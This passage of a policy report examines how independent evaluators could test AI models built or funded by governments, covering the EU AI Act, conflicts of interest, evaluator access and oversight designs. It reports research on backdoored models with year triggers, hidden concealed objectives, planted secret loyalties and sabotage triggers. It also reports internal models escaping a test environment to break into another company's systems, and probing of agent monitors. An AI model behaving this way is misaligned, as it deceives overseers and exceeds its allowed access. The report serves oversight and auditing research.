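If EUROPA used all 400 billion of its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, well above the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk. But the competition favoured a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. If EUROPA used 40 billion at a time, it would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of the threshold.

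EFAI could cross the threshold more easily. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take about seven million hours to reach 10²⁵ calculations. That is 7% of the annual computing time that Le Fil IA reports for the whole laboratory.

The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can decide that a model below it has systemic risk, and it can accept a provider's argument that one above it does not. In a borderline case, the Commission would therefore decide whether a model it sponsors must undergo a safety evaluation. A decision not to classify a model might attract much less attention than a lenient test report, because there would be no results to question.

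Article 2's research exclusions create a larger gap. They cover models built and used solely for scientific research and development, and any research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This spares a university from preparing compliance documents for every experiment. But EFAI, as a research laboratory, could train a very capable model and use it internally for years. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could cause harm through the laboratory's own computer systems, without the AI Office having had the power to test it.

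Publishing the weights would normally end the exclusion, because a model can be on the market even if it is free. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they have systemic risk. A provider that plans to market a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold, so the AI Office may hear about a large model before its release. The exclusion would be difficult to apply if a laboratory shared a model with hundreds of outside scientists and still called its purpose purely scientific. The Commission would have to decide whether to accept that description from a laboratory it supports.

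### The scientific panel and other independent bodies

A scientific panel is the AI Act's main source of independent advice on these models. Under Article 68, the Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise and their independence from AI providers. They may not seek or take instructions, and they must publish a declaration of interests. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk.

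An alert from the panel could embarrass a Commission that wanted to ignore a problem with its own project, but the Commission does not have to act on it. The panel also cannot demand documents from a developer and must ask the Commission to request them. The AI Office provides the panel's secretariat. Austria's data protection authority had a similar weakness, because it relied on a government department's staff.

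Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. They must meet the same criteria as panel members, including independence from every AI provider, which rules out Domyn's employees and probably EFAI's advisers. The criteria do not include independence from the Commission, so a professor whose institute depends on Commission grants could qualify, and perhaps so could someone who helped choose EUROPA. The AI Office is responsible for managing the experts' conflicts of interest, but in these cases the conflict would involve the Commission itself.

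National authorities mostly supervise AI systems, meaning products that use models, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Article 70 requires them to work "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have adequate money and staff. Unlike the electricity directive, it does not give their leaders a fixed term or limit the grounds for dismissing them. It also does not require a government to separate the authority from a ministry that builds AI systems. An authority under political pressure could cite the general principle of independence but would have few specific rules to rely on.

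Article 74 of the Act makes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) the market supervisor for EU institutions. The EDPS is much better protected. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, appoint the supervisor for five years, and only the Court of Justice can remove the supervisor from office. So if the Commission built a chatbot to assess grant applications, an independent body would supervise it.

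It is less clear who would supervise an EU institution that develops the underlying general-purpose model. Article 70 makes the EDPS the competent authority for EU institutions that fall under the Act, while Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over the rules for general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 88 would have the Commission supervise its own model if it built one. The EDPS could still examine products that used the model and how its developers handled personal data, but neither would test whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

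EFAI's legal form could therefore affect who supervises it. If the founders create an ordinary foundation under national law, the laboratory will be a provider like any other. If they create a joint undertaking like EuroHPC, it will be an EU body, and the EDPS will have at least some authority over it. The lower maximum fines for EU institutions might then also apply.

Article 2 also excludes military, defence and national security uses from the Act. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so it applies to a private company's military system as well as a ministry's. If the public can also use a model, the Act still covers its civilian uses. But if one of EFAI's founding states adapted a model exclusively for its intelligence service, the AI Office could not evaluate that version. The state could appoint its own evaluator, but the Act would not require one or protect its independence.

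### Britain's evaluators and investors in one department

Britain has a specialist evaluator, the AI Security Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without a law defining its powers or protecting its head. The same department has a separate Sovereign AI Unit, which supports and invests in British AI, and both units are under the same secretary of state.

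The department showed how close the institute and the sovereign AI team are in February 2025, when it renamed the institute. In the same announcement, it presented a partnership with the American AI company Anthropic and credited the sovereign AI team with arranging it. The institute had already tested Anthropic's models. A partnership like this does not give Britain a share in the company, but ministers who want the partnership to succeed would not welcome a damaging report from their own department.

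The institute has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so outsiders can build similar tests and compare results. This is a useful check on publicly available models. It helps less with unreleased models, where the institute depends on the developer's cooperation and can lose access if the relationship deteriorates.

Britain's conflict of interest is still fairly mild because the department mainly supports other developers. It would become more serious if the government bought, say, 20% of a company whose models the institute tested. The secretary of state would then be in much the same position as the Slovak transport minister before 2007, who managed the state's shares in the telephone company and wrote the telecoms laws.

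### Spain's public model and its supervisor

Spain has used a public institution to build ALIA, a family of open language models that covers Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, among other languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the largest of the first models, with 40 billion parameters, on its MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. The Spanish government holds 60% of the centre, the Catalan government 30% and a university 10%.

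Spain's digital ministry promotes ALIA and also oversees AESIA, the agency Spain set up to supervise AI. AESIA has its own director and headquarters, in A Coruña, but its 2023 statute made its president the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, who was also in charge of promoting AI in Spain. The agency and the ministry are under the same minister, and having this official as president makes the agency less separate from the ministry than the organisation chart suggests.

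Only the Commission, not AESIA, can supervise ALIA as a general-purpose model. This makes the supervision more independent of the Spanish government, because no Spanish minister can instruct the Commission's AI Office, dismiss its staff or cut its budget. The Commission's exclusive power therefore largely solves the independence problem for a model that a single member state builds, although it creates that problem for EUROPA.

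The AI Office has little reason to test ALIA closely, however. The 40-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly nine trillion tokens, which works out at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a quarter of the threshold. It is also far less capable than the best models, so the lack of a compulsory test for dangerous abilities is a small worry, though it would be a more serious one for a much larger successor.

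The more immediate conflict concerns products. When the Spanish government presented ALIA in January 2025, it planned a chatbot for tax agency staff and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure earlier. If the medical tool missed more cases in women than in men, AESIA or another Spanish authority might have to order changes to one of the government's flagship projects, even though the Commission has power over the model.

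### American evaluators under one president

The main civilian evaluator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and said it would "evaluate and enhance" American AI innovation. Evaluating and enhancing are separate tasks, and the AI Office has a similar pair.

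Private companies build the leading American models, so the government's interest is mostly in seeing them beat foreign rivals. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the American models it used for comparison. The finding may well be correct, and other researchers can check it because DeepSeek publishes its weights. But a sceptical reader has reason to discount it, because CAISI's job includes helping DeepSeek's American competitors.

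The Energy Department is closer to both building and evaluating AI models. In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to use its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to train AI models for research. The department also has the government's main expertise in nuclear weapons, and its specialists help test whether AI models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. If these specialists tested one of the department's own models, the builders and evaluators would work in different units under the same secretary.

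CAISI would be a more distant evaluator of those models because it belongs to another department. But the US president appoints both secretaries and can dismiss either at any time, so moving evaluation to another department gives less protection when the president personally supports the project. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is outside this chain of command, but it audits programmes and does not routinely test frontier models.

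Secrecy would make a president's influence harder to detect. Evaluators have good reason to withhold test questions about weapons, since the questions could help an attacker, but much less reason to withhold the rules for which models they test and what counts as passing. Without seeing those rules, nobody outside the government can tell whether a favoured developer faced an easier test than its competitors.

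### Funding a model and owning one

Governments' stakes in these projects range from a year of computing time to a majority share in the institution that trained the model. The last column of the table gives the position on the ladder of separation.

| Project | Public stake | Evaluator | Authority over both sides | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Computing time from seven states; ownership unclear | AI Office | The Commission, as a sponsor | Separate unit, same organisation |
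| EUROPA | One year of computing time; a private company leads | AI Office | The Commission | Separate unit, same organisation |
| ALIA, as a model | Publicly owned centre trained it | AI Office | None in Spain | Outside the national government |
| ALIA, in products | Digital ministry promotes it | AESIA and other Spanish authorities | Digital ministry, in AESIA's case | Separate agency, same minister |
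| British sovereign AI | Support for companies and investment in them | AI Security Institute | Science and technology secretary | Separate unit, same organisation |
| US Energy Department models | Government laboratories build them | CAISI, or the department's own specialists | The president, or the energy secretary | Agency under another minister, or separate unit |

An owner has an interest in how a model is evaluated for as long as it keeps the model, because a bad evaluation even in the fifth year can reduce the value of its shares or force it to pay for repairs. A funder's interest is usually strongest around the announcement and launch. By the time someone discovers a serious fault in EUROPA, the computing award may have ended and a different commissioner may be in charge, which would make it easier for the Commission to admit the mistake.

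A funder can also have more power than an owner, at least for a while. A government that provides most of a project's computing time can end the project by refusing to renew that time, while a government with 10% of a company's shares may have little say in how the company trains a model. Developers may therefore hesitate to report a problem that would embarrass the people deciding on their next award. EFAI would combine funding with hosting, because much of the training would run on the states' own machines.

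An AI version of the telecoms rule on separating owners from regulators would probably cover the Barcelona centre but not EUROPA, which a private consortium is building. The broader reasoning of the German data protection case fits EUROPA better because the Commission, though it owns no part of Domyn, is a partner in the project and sees it as important to Europe's economy.

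## The access, skills and powers an evaluator needs

An evaluator can be legally separate from everyone who paid for a model and still learn very little about it. If the developer offers only a chat window and five working days, an independent team will find only the obvious faults. Telecoms law mostly didn't need to address this problem, because an approval body could take a telephone apart. The developer of an unreleased frontier model, by contrast, holds nearly everything that would help a tester and decides how much of it to share.

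### What each kind of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and they may train it further on their own examples. With white-box access, they see all the internal calculations and can alter them to see how the answers change.

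Black-box testing can reveal a dangerous ability, particularly if the developer supplies a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse requests. But testers cannot try every possible request. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes if it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the security holes.

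Further training, which requires grey-box access, can bring out abilities that a model's safety training has suppressed. This matters for EUROPA because anyone who downloads its published weights will be able to do the same. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that people who design tests for openly released models need the same access that misusers will have. White-box access also lets evaluators look for internal patterns that accompany dishonest answers, or interfere with the model's calculations to trigger behaviour that no request had produced.

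Evaluators also need information about how the developer made and tested the model. If they can search the training data, they can see which dangerous subjects the model may have learned and test the model on those. The developer's own test records may show that it published only the results from tests with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI once gave METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A statement like that is quicker to provide than the results, but outsiders have to trust it.

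Even generous access can be of little use if evaluators have too little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had about a week. In a week, a team can run its existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

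An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically sees only a model's inputs and outputs, and needs the developer's cooperation for anything more (*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, 2026). The European Commission has drafted rules that would let its evaluators demand the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). With such rules in force, the main limits on the Commission's AI Office would be its staff and its willingness to use the power.

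### Searching for an objective that someone has hidden

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues shows how much access can matter. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often use a second model to score a model's answers during training, and these scoring models have biases. One might, for example, give long answers higher scores even when short ones would be better. The researchers trained their model to exploit known biases of this kind, and then trained it not to reveal this.

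Four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Their methods included questioning it, examining its internal calculations and analysing its training data. Three teams found the objective. Dillingham and colleagues report that the fourth could only query the model, and note that most outside auditors are in the same position. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. This is plausible because documents that teach a model an objective may describe it openly even if the model's answers never do.

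The unsuccessful team had neither the training data nor the weights, so its failure does not show which it needed more. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested investigative tools on a much larger scale. The researchers planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best tool, which used another AI model to write a wide variety of opening texts for the investigated model to continue.

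Tools that read or altered the models' internal calculations did worse than that, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence that the agent failed to recognise. So access to the weights helps only an investigator who knows how to use it, and skilled people might have done better than this agent. The result does not weaken the case for seeing training data, because none of the tools searched it.

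An evaluator of EUROPA should ask for the training data first. The weights will become public anyway, but that won't give the evaluator the data. A public laboratory can probably also share the data more easily than a company, since it has fewer commercial secrets to protect.

### Working inside the laboratory

Even a close examination of a model may not show evaluators how its developer uses it. Laboratories let AI agents write code and run experiments on the laboratories' internal systems, where an agent can do damage before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends giving outside evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, usually in the developer's offices. An embedded evaluator could read an agent's logs and then ask an engineer why nobody had responded to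 an alarm.

In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly see the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

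In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive it. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these agreements fall short of the promise. Developers can also reduce access that they offer voluntarily.

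Readers of a safety report need to know how much the evaluators could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for this purpose. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells its auditors. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. Even a very good report on a European public model would therefore depend partly on the laboratory's honesty.

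### A small pool of experts

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned it at a developer. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) identifies finding enough qualified auditors as a challenge for the new field. The institute's founder came from OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces similar careers at the 12 evaluation bodies in the AI Evaluator Forum and objects that many of these bodies also depend on the same circle of wealthy donors.

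These ties do not prove that anyone's findings are wrong. Someone who has trained models at OpenAI knows where a developer might cut corners, and may have left over a disagreement about safety. But former colleagues can share assumptions as well as loyalties. For this reason, NASA asks its software checkers to form their own understanding of a problem, which is harder when everyone in the field learned from the same few employers.

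The same organisations also work with both developers and public bodies. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with five large developers, which have given it access to their models and free use of them. It also gives technical help to the AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. An evaluator of a European public model could hire METR, which has no obvious stake in the laboratory's success, but the evaluator would then rely on an organisation that needs the goodwill of the laboratory's American competitors.

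Evaluators can also depend on others for computing power. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests were still at most partly independent if someone else controlled the computers, data, money and model access. They found a similar division of work in joint tests by national AI safety institutes, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The AI Office is their example of a body that ran tests designed by others.

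EuroHPC is the obvious source of public computing time for a European evaluator, but it also provides computing time for EUROPA. If the evaluator had to apply there for each round of tests, it would be asking the model's sponsor for help and competing with the model's developers for the same machines.

Some tests also require security clearance. Officials cannot show classified data on engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons to every capable evaluator, and Thurnherr and colleagues think private organisations could never work with the most sensitive material. But they warn against exaggerating the need. Much testing for biological risk, such as checking how well a model helps someone find out why a laboratory procedure failed, requires no classified data. This distinction matters more when the state is the developer, because the government that wants a good result also decides who gets clearance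 and could exclude an expert critic without giving a reason.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and the freedom to choose what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

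Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the AEF-1 standard's rules on conflicts of interest. In his reading, the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator owned by a competitor must disclose this but may still take part. He also objects that the standard is lenient about family and friends, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As an example, he imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, starts an evaluation body with money from their father's charity, and receives a generous job offer from his sister while testing her model.

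In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* set stricter rules for evaluators who work inside companies. Lawmakers in several US states have adopted or proposed rules for "independent verification organisations", which are licensed private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that a California law will let such bodies earn official recognition but does not require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

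| Proposal | What it requires on conflicts of interest |
|---|---|
| AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman describes it | A check on evaluators' employment; disclosure of ownership by a competitor |
| Conditions for embedded evaluators, AI Evaluator Forum | No ownership or control by a frontier company, no other significant business with one, no pay that depends on findings; disclosure of other conflicts |
| Frontier auditing, Brundage and colleagues | Disclosure of financial relationships; standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor; waiting periods for people moving between auditors and industry, in both directions |
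| Embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues | Terms on independence agreed in advance; editorial control for the evaluator |
| California's law on verification organisations | Proof of independence to a state agency before recognition |
| Ohio's proposed licence | Proof of independence from the AI industry |

Most of these rules assume that the developer is a company. In Ohio, an evaluator could prove its independence from the AI industry while being funded entirely by a government that was building a model. Brundage and colleagues come closest to covering this case, because they want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. However, their detailed safeguards mostly concern business relationships.

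The usual advice on funding also works differently for a public model. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Government funding would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but for a model the government has built, that money would come from the developer's own sponsor.

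### The price of closeness

An embedded evaluator sees more than an outsider but also depends more on the developer, which grants access to the site, answers questions and decides whether to invite the same team back. After working alongside the developer's engineers for a year, the evaluator may also find it unpleasant to report that a friend among them ignored a warning. A tester who only queries the model remotely doesn't form these friendships, but may never learn that there was a warning.

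Nuclear regulators face the same problem with inspectors based full-time at power stations, so they rotate them. Rotation would take up a lot of working time in AI because each newcomer has to learn the laboratory's systems. Suppose an evaluator keeps 12 people inside a laboratory for three years each, and a replacement needs six months to become useful. Four people would leave every year, and the team would lose two of its 12 person-years of work annually, or a sixth of its capacity.

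A cooling-off period stops evaluators from going straight to a job at the laboratory they have just tested, so they have less reason to please it. It also stops them from taking the developer's secrets straight to a competitor. But when few people have the necessary skills, a long ban may keep the best ones from becoming evaluators. Excluding anyone who worked at a laboratory in the past two years would rule out the people who know the newest models best. If evaluators had to wait before joining a laboratory, the evaluation body would probably have to pay them in the meantime.

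Disclosure takes almost no effort and lets readers judge a report with the author's history in mind, but the conflict of interest remains. Pay that does not depend on findings removes the crudest incentive, but the hope of another contract can still influence an evaluator on a fixed fee. Bak-Coleman makes the same point about future access, which AEF-1 cannot control because it applies to one evaluation at a time.

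Using several evaluators would reduce the damage any one of them could do by being too lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to admit more than one organisation and let them explain where they disagree. Having several evaluators would also take up more of the small pool of experts, so a laboratory might combine a small permanent internal team with outsiders who repeat the team's most important tests.

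### From a finding to a decision

Evaluators need legal protection to report freely. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or being sued. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend safe harbours, which protect people who test in good faith and follow established practice. For a government-built model, a safe harbour would have to cover criminal law as well as the confidentiality lawsuits a company can threaten, because a state can prosecute an official for revealing a secret.

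Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers if the removals affected the conclusions. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) also recommends as much transparency as possible by default, including enough detail for others to repeat the tests where feasible.

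These rules are harder to apply to a government. A company that removes a paragraph as a trade secret can face a regulator or a judge who disagrees. A ministry can classify the paragraph, and the official who reviews that decision may work for the same minister. Some secrecy is justified. If a model produced a recipe for a nerve agent, the report should include that fact but leave out the recipe.

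A published finding can have no effect if nobody has to respond to it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Under the proposal from Charnock and colleagues, a senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, serious disputes would go to the board, and the company would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. Eventually, the most serious unresolved concerns would go to a government body. If the laboratory is public, that last step could return the problem to the minister or commissioner who sponsored the model. Whether the evaluator should have the power to stop a release is a separate design choice.

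### Civil servants who test a government's model

A government can order its own laboratory to open every file, while an evaluator may have to negotiate with a company for months. But the same government has interests that evaluators should examine. Dillingham and colleagues note that all official US evaluators of frontier models belong to the executive branch and that their evaluations are classified. These evaluators have good reason to look for a model's hidden loyalty to its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president's administration. Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team under Congress to look for loyalty to the administration.

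Rules against owning shares would do little at a laboratory such as EFAI, which will have none to sell. An evaluator is more likely to want a research grant, time on a supercomputer or a permanent post. Civil services also encourage staff to move between departments, so a transfer from the evaluating body to the laboratory could look like an ordinary promotion, even though a company hiring its own auditor would attract suspicion. Austria's data protection authority had this problem when a government department decided the career prospects of the official who ran the authority's daily work.

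A cooling-off rule for a public model would therefore have to cover moves between public bodies, including temporary ones. The rule would be awkward in a small country, where the national computing centre and the evaluator might be the only two public employers for a specialist in AI security. Such a country could recruit evaluators from abroad or share a team with its neighbours, but it would have to give foreigners access to a model it may have built partly to avoid depending on them.

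## Designing an evaluator for a publicly built model

The Belgian telephone company lost its power to approve telephones because a retailer wanted to sell them, the law that gave the company this power was public, and a European court could overrule Belgium. All three conditions may be missing for a publicly built AI model. Competitors might not lose any sales because of a lenient evaluation, the government might keep the model secret, and few states outside the EU answer to a higher body that could enforce a separation rule. A government that copies the telecoms rules for AI therefore needs substitutes for the people and institutions that made them work.

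### Substitutes for the competitor, the public record and the higher court

GB-Inno-BM sold telephones, so it had a commercial reason to go to court. The people whom a lenient AI evaluation endangers don't yet know they are at risk. They might be patients at a hospital whose computers a criminal attacks two years later with the model's help. A rival laboratory could complain if evaluators treated its model more harshly than the government's, but it might be just as happy with lenient tests for everyone.

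Legislators could give outside groups standing (the right to bring a case) even if they have suffered no loss themselves. Similarly, a 2006 EU regulation lets environmental organisations ask an EU institution to review some of its decisions, and go to the EU courts if the answer does not satisfy them. A consumer association or a university could have the same right over the release of a publicly built model. Judges could check whether the evaluator ran the tests its rules required and whether the laboratory responded to the evaluator's findings, though they are poorly placed to decide whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Competitors would be tempted to use these cases to delay a release, so the courts would need short deadlines.

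Secrecy is harder to deal with. The 1988 telecoms directive made governments publish their specifications and approval procedures, but a government could hide even the existence of an AI model. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting officials classify the contents of a safety record, but not its existence. A public register might then show that a laboratory trained a model in March, that evaluators tested it for three dangers and that one of their reports is secret. A spy would learn very little from this, but members of parliament would know that there was a secret report they could ask for.

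Fixed dates for reporting to parliament would also make it harder to suppress a finding. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what safeguards the US government would need if it took over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. Under one existing safeguard, the defence secretary must send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year. The reports become public within 60 days, without any material that could endanger national security.

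Britain has tested its own coins in public for more than seven centuries, without waiting for a competitor to complain. At the Trial of the Pyx, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite as a precedent, a jury of goldsmiths weighs and tests coins from the Royal Mint, and the Mint has no say in the result. Coins are much easier to test than AI models because two honest goldsmiths who weigh the same coin will get the same weight.

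Other states could take over part of the European Commission's role as an outside enforcer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a national AI project may make other states fear for their own security and prosperity, which gives them a motive to look closely. It proposes an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Even as enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1987 treaty to let each other inspect their missile bases. But AI models are harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted, because a government can show inspectors one model and keep another on a different computer. Review by other states would therefore work best for a government that wants to reassure its partners and has little to hide from them.

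Rules might be difficult to enforce against a laboratory that several states create by treaty. The convention behind CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives it immunities that protect it from political pressure, according to the policy institute Chatham House. An evaluator could use the same protection, but an AI laboratory with these immunities might be able to ignore a national court, so its founders would need to waive them in cases about safety.

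European advisers have so far worried more about foreign and private developers than about public European ones. In November 2026 the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group recommended that Europe become able to evaluate AI independently of "the companies and non-European actors that develop them" (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*). That wording does not cover a non-profit laboratory that European governments set up.

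### Evaluators close to the laboratory

A testing unit inside the laboratory would have the best access and could start work before training finished. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that government AI in general needs outside auditors as well as internal audit units.

CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for a joint European laboratory, proposes mostly internal safeguards. A board of political representatives from the member states would approve major decisions about releasing models, possibly with a Commission representative to break ties. Voting power could partly depend on how much each country had invested. A separate group of experts, outside the laboratory director's authority, would audit the safety rules and advise on releases. But the board would appoint these experts and could reject their advice, and no outside body would formally oversee the board.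 The states that paid for the model would therefore decide whether it was safe enough to release.

CFG would put politicians openly in charge because it expects governments to influence a politically important laboratory anyway, and fears that a board that only looked neutral would let them do so covertly. This is a good reason to let politicians make the decision, but not to let them choose the people who report the facts. In its later advice on the Commission's Frontier AI Initiative, CFG listed five choices that the founders had to get right, from the mission to the leadership, but did not include an outside evaluator.

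An agency under the ministry that funds the laboratory would have its own staff and director, and the minister could order the laboratory to give them access. But the minister could also withhold a report until after the launch. If the agency were moved to another ministry, as Slovakia did with its shares in the telephone company, the sponsoring minister would need a second minister's cooperation to do this. The move would help less with a joint laboratory, because the cabinets of all the founding states would have announced the project together.

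### An evaluator that answers to parliament

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, has published two proposals for an evaluator in the legislature. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* would put the evaluator in Congress's Government Accountability Office or in a new body with similar protection from the president. Dillingham and colleagues would use an existing congressional agency or revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995.

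The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that the government uses, including the commercial models that most offices rely on. It would attack them to check whether they put the law ahead of any executive branch official. It would also look for hidden objectives, such as a general ideological bias or a trigger that makes a model sabotage its work on a particular date. Another hidden objective could be loyalty to one person, which might lead a model to overlook evidence against that person when it analyses intelligence. The evaluator would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

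FAI argues partly that existing evaluators have little motive to check models for loyalty to their own administration, and partly that the administration has power over AI developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers, the Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and other officials can bring antitrust cases. A company might bias its model without being asked, because it can guess what would please its most important customer. The Court of Justice had the same concern about Germany's data protection authorities.

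The argument is stronger for a model that the government builds itself, because officials would control the training data directly and would not need a company to guess their wishes. As an interim step, FAI wants independent researchers to start testing commercial models now, without waiting for Congress, so that people would notice if a later government shut the researchers out. But this step would not work for a government-built model, because researchers can buy access to a commercial model but not to a secret government one.

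FAI also expects some developers to welcome the tests. If an official asked a company to build a hidden loyalty into its model, the company could truthfully reply that the evaluator would catch it. That is optimistic unless the evaluator gets the weights and training data, because in the 2025 hidden-objective experiment, the team that could only query the model did not find the objective.

A congressional evaluator would need new technical staff. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the inspectors general have the expertise to examine an AGI project's safety work. The evaluator probably also couldn't stop a release, because the US Supreme Court ruled in Bowsher v. Synar (1986), a case about the head of the GAO, that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove. The evaluator could publish a damning report, but someone else would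 have to act on it.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress pass a law creating a separate board with binding powers over a government AGI project. The project would need the board's permission before the main phase of training, after that phase, before using the model internally, and each time it gave the model access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. Approving the most consequential steps would require more than a simple majority of the board.

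The board's main precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the US Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites and is probably the closest existing parallel to an overseer of a secret public AI laboratory. The president nominates up to five experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them. The department must give them access to its sites and respond to their recommendations, but it can reject their advice. The AI board could refuse permission, but the president who wanted the project would still nominate the board's members.

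In most European countries the government has a majority in parliament, so an evaluator that answers to parliament could still depend on the government's allies. A law could reduce this risk by requiring a two-thirds vote to appoint or dismiss the evaluator's head and by fixing its budget for several years. For a joint European laboratory, the evaluator could answer to the European Parliament, which does not keep any national government in power.

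### An evaluator from outside the project

A founding government cannot dismiss another country's evaluators or cut their pay. If seven EU states founded a laboratory, its evaluators might come from Sweden or Canada, if those countries had no part in launching it. The founders could still refuse the evaluators entry unless the laboratory's founding treaty gave them a right to it.

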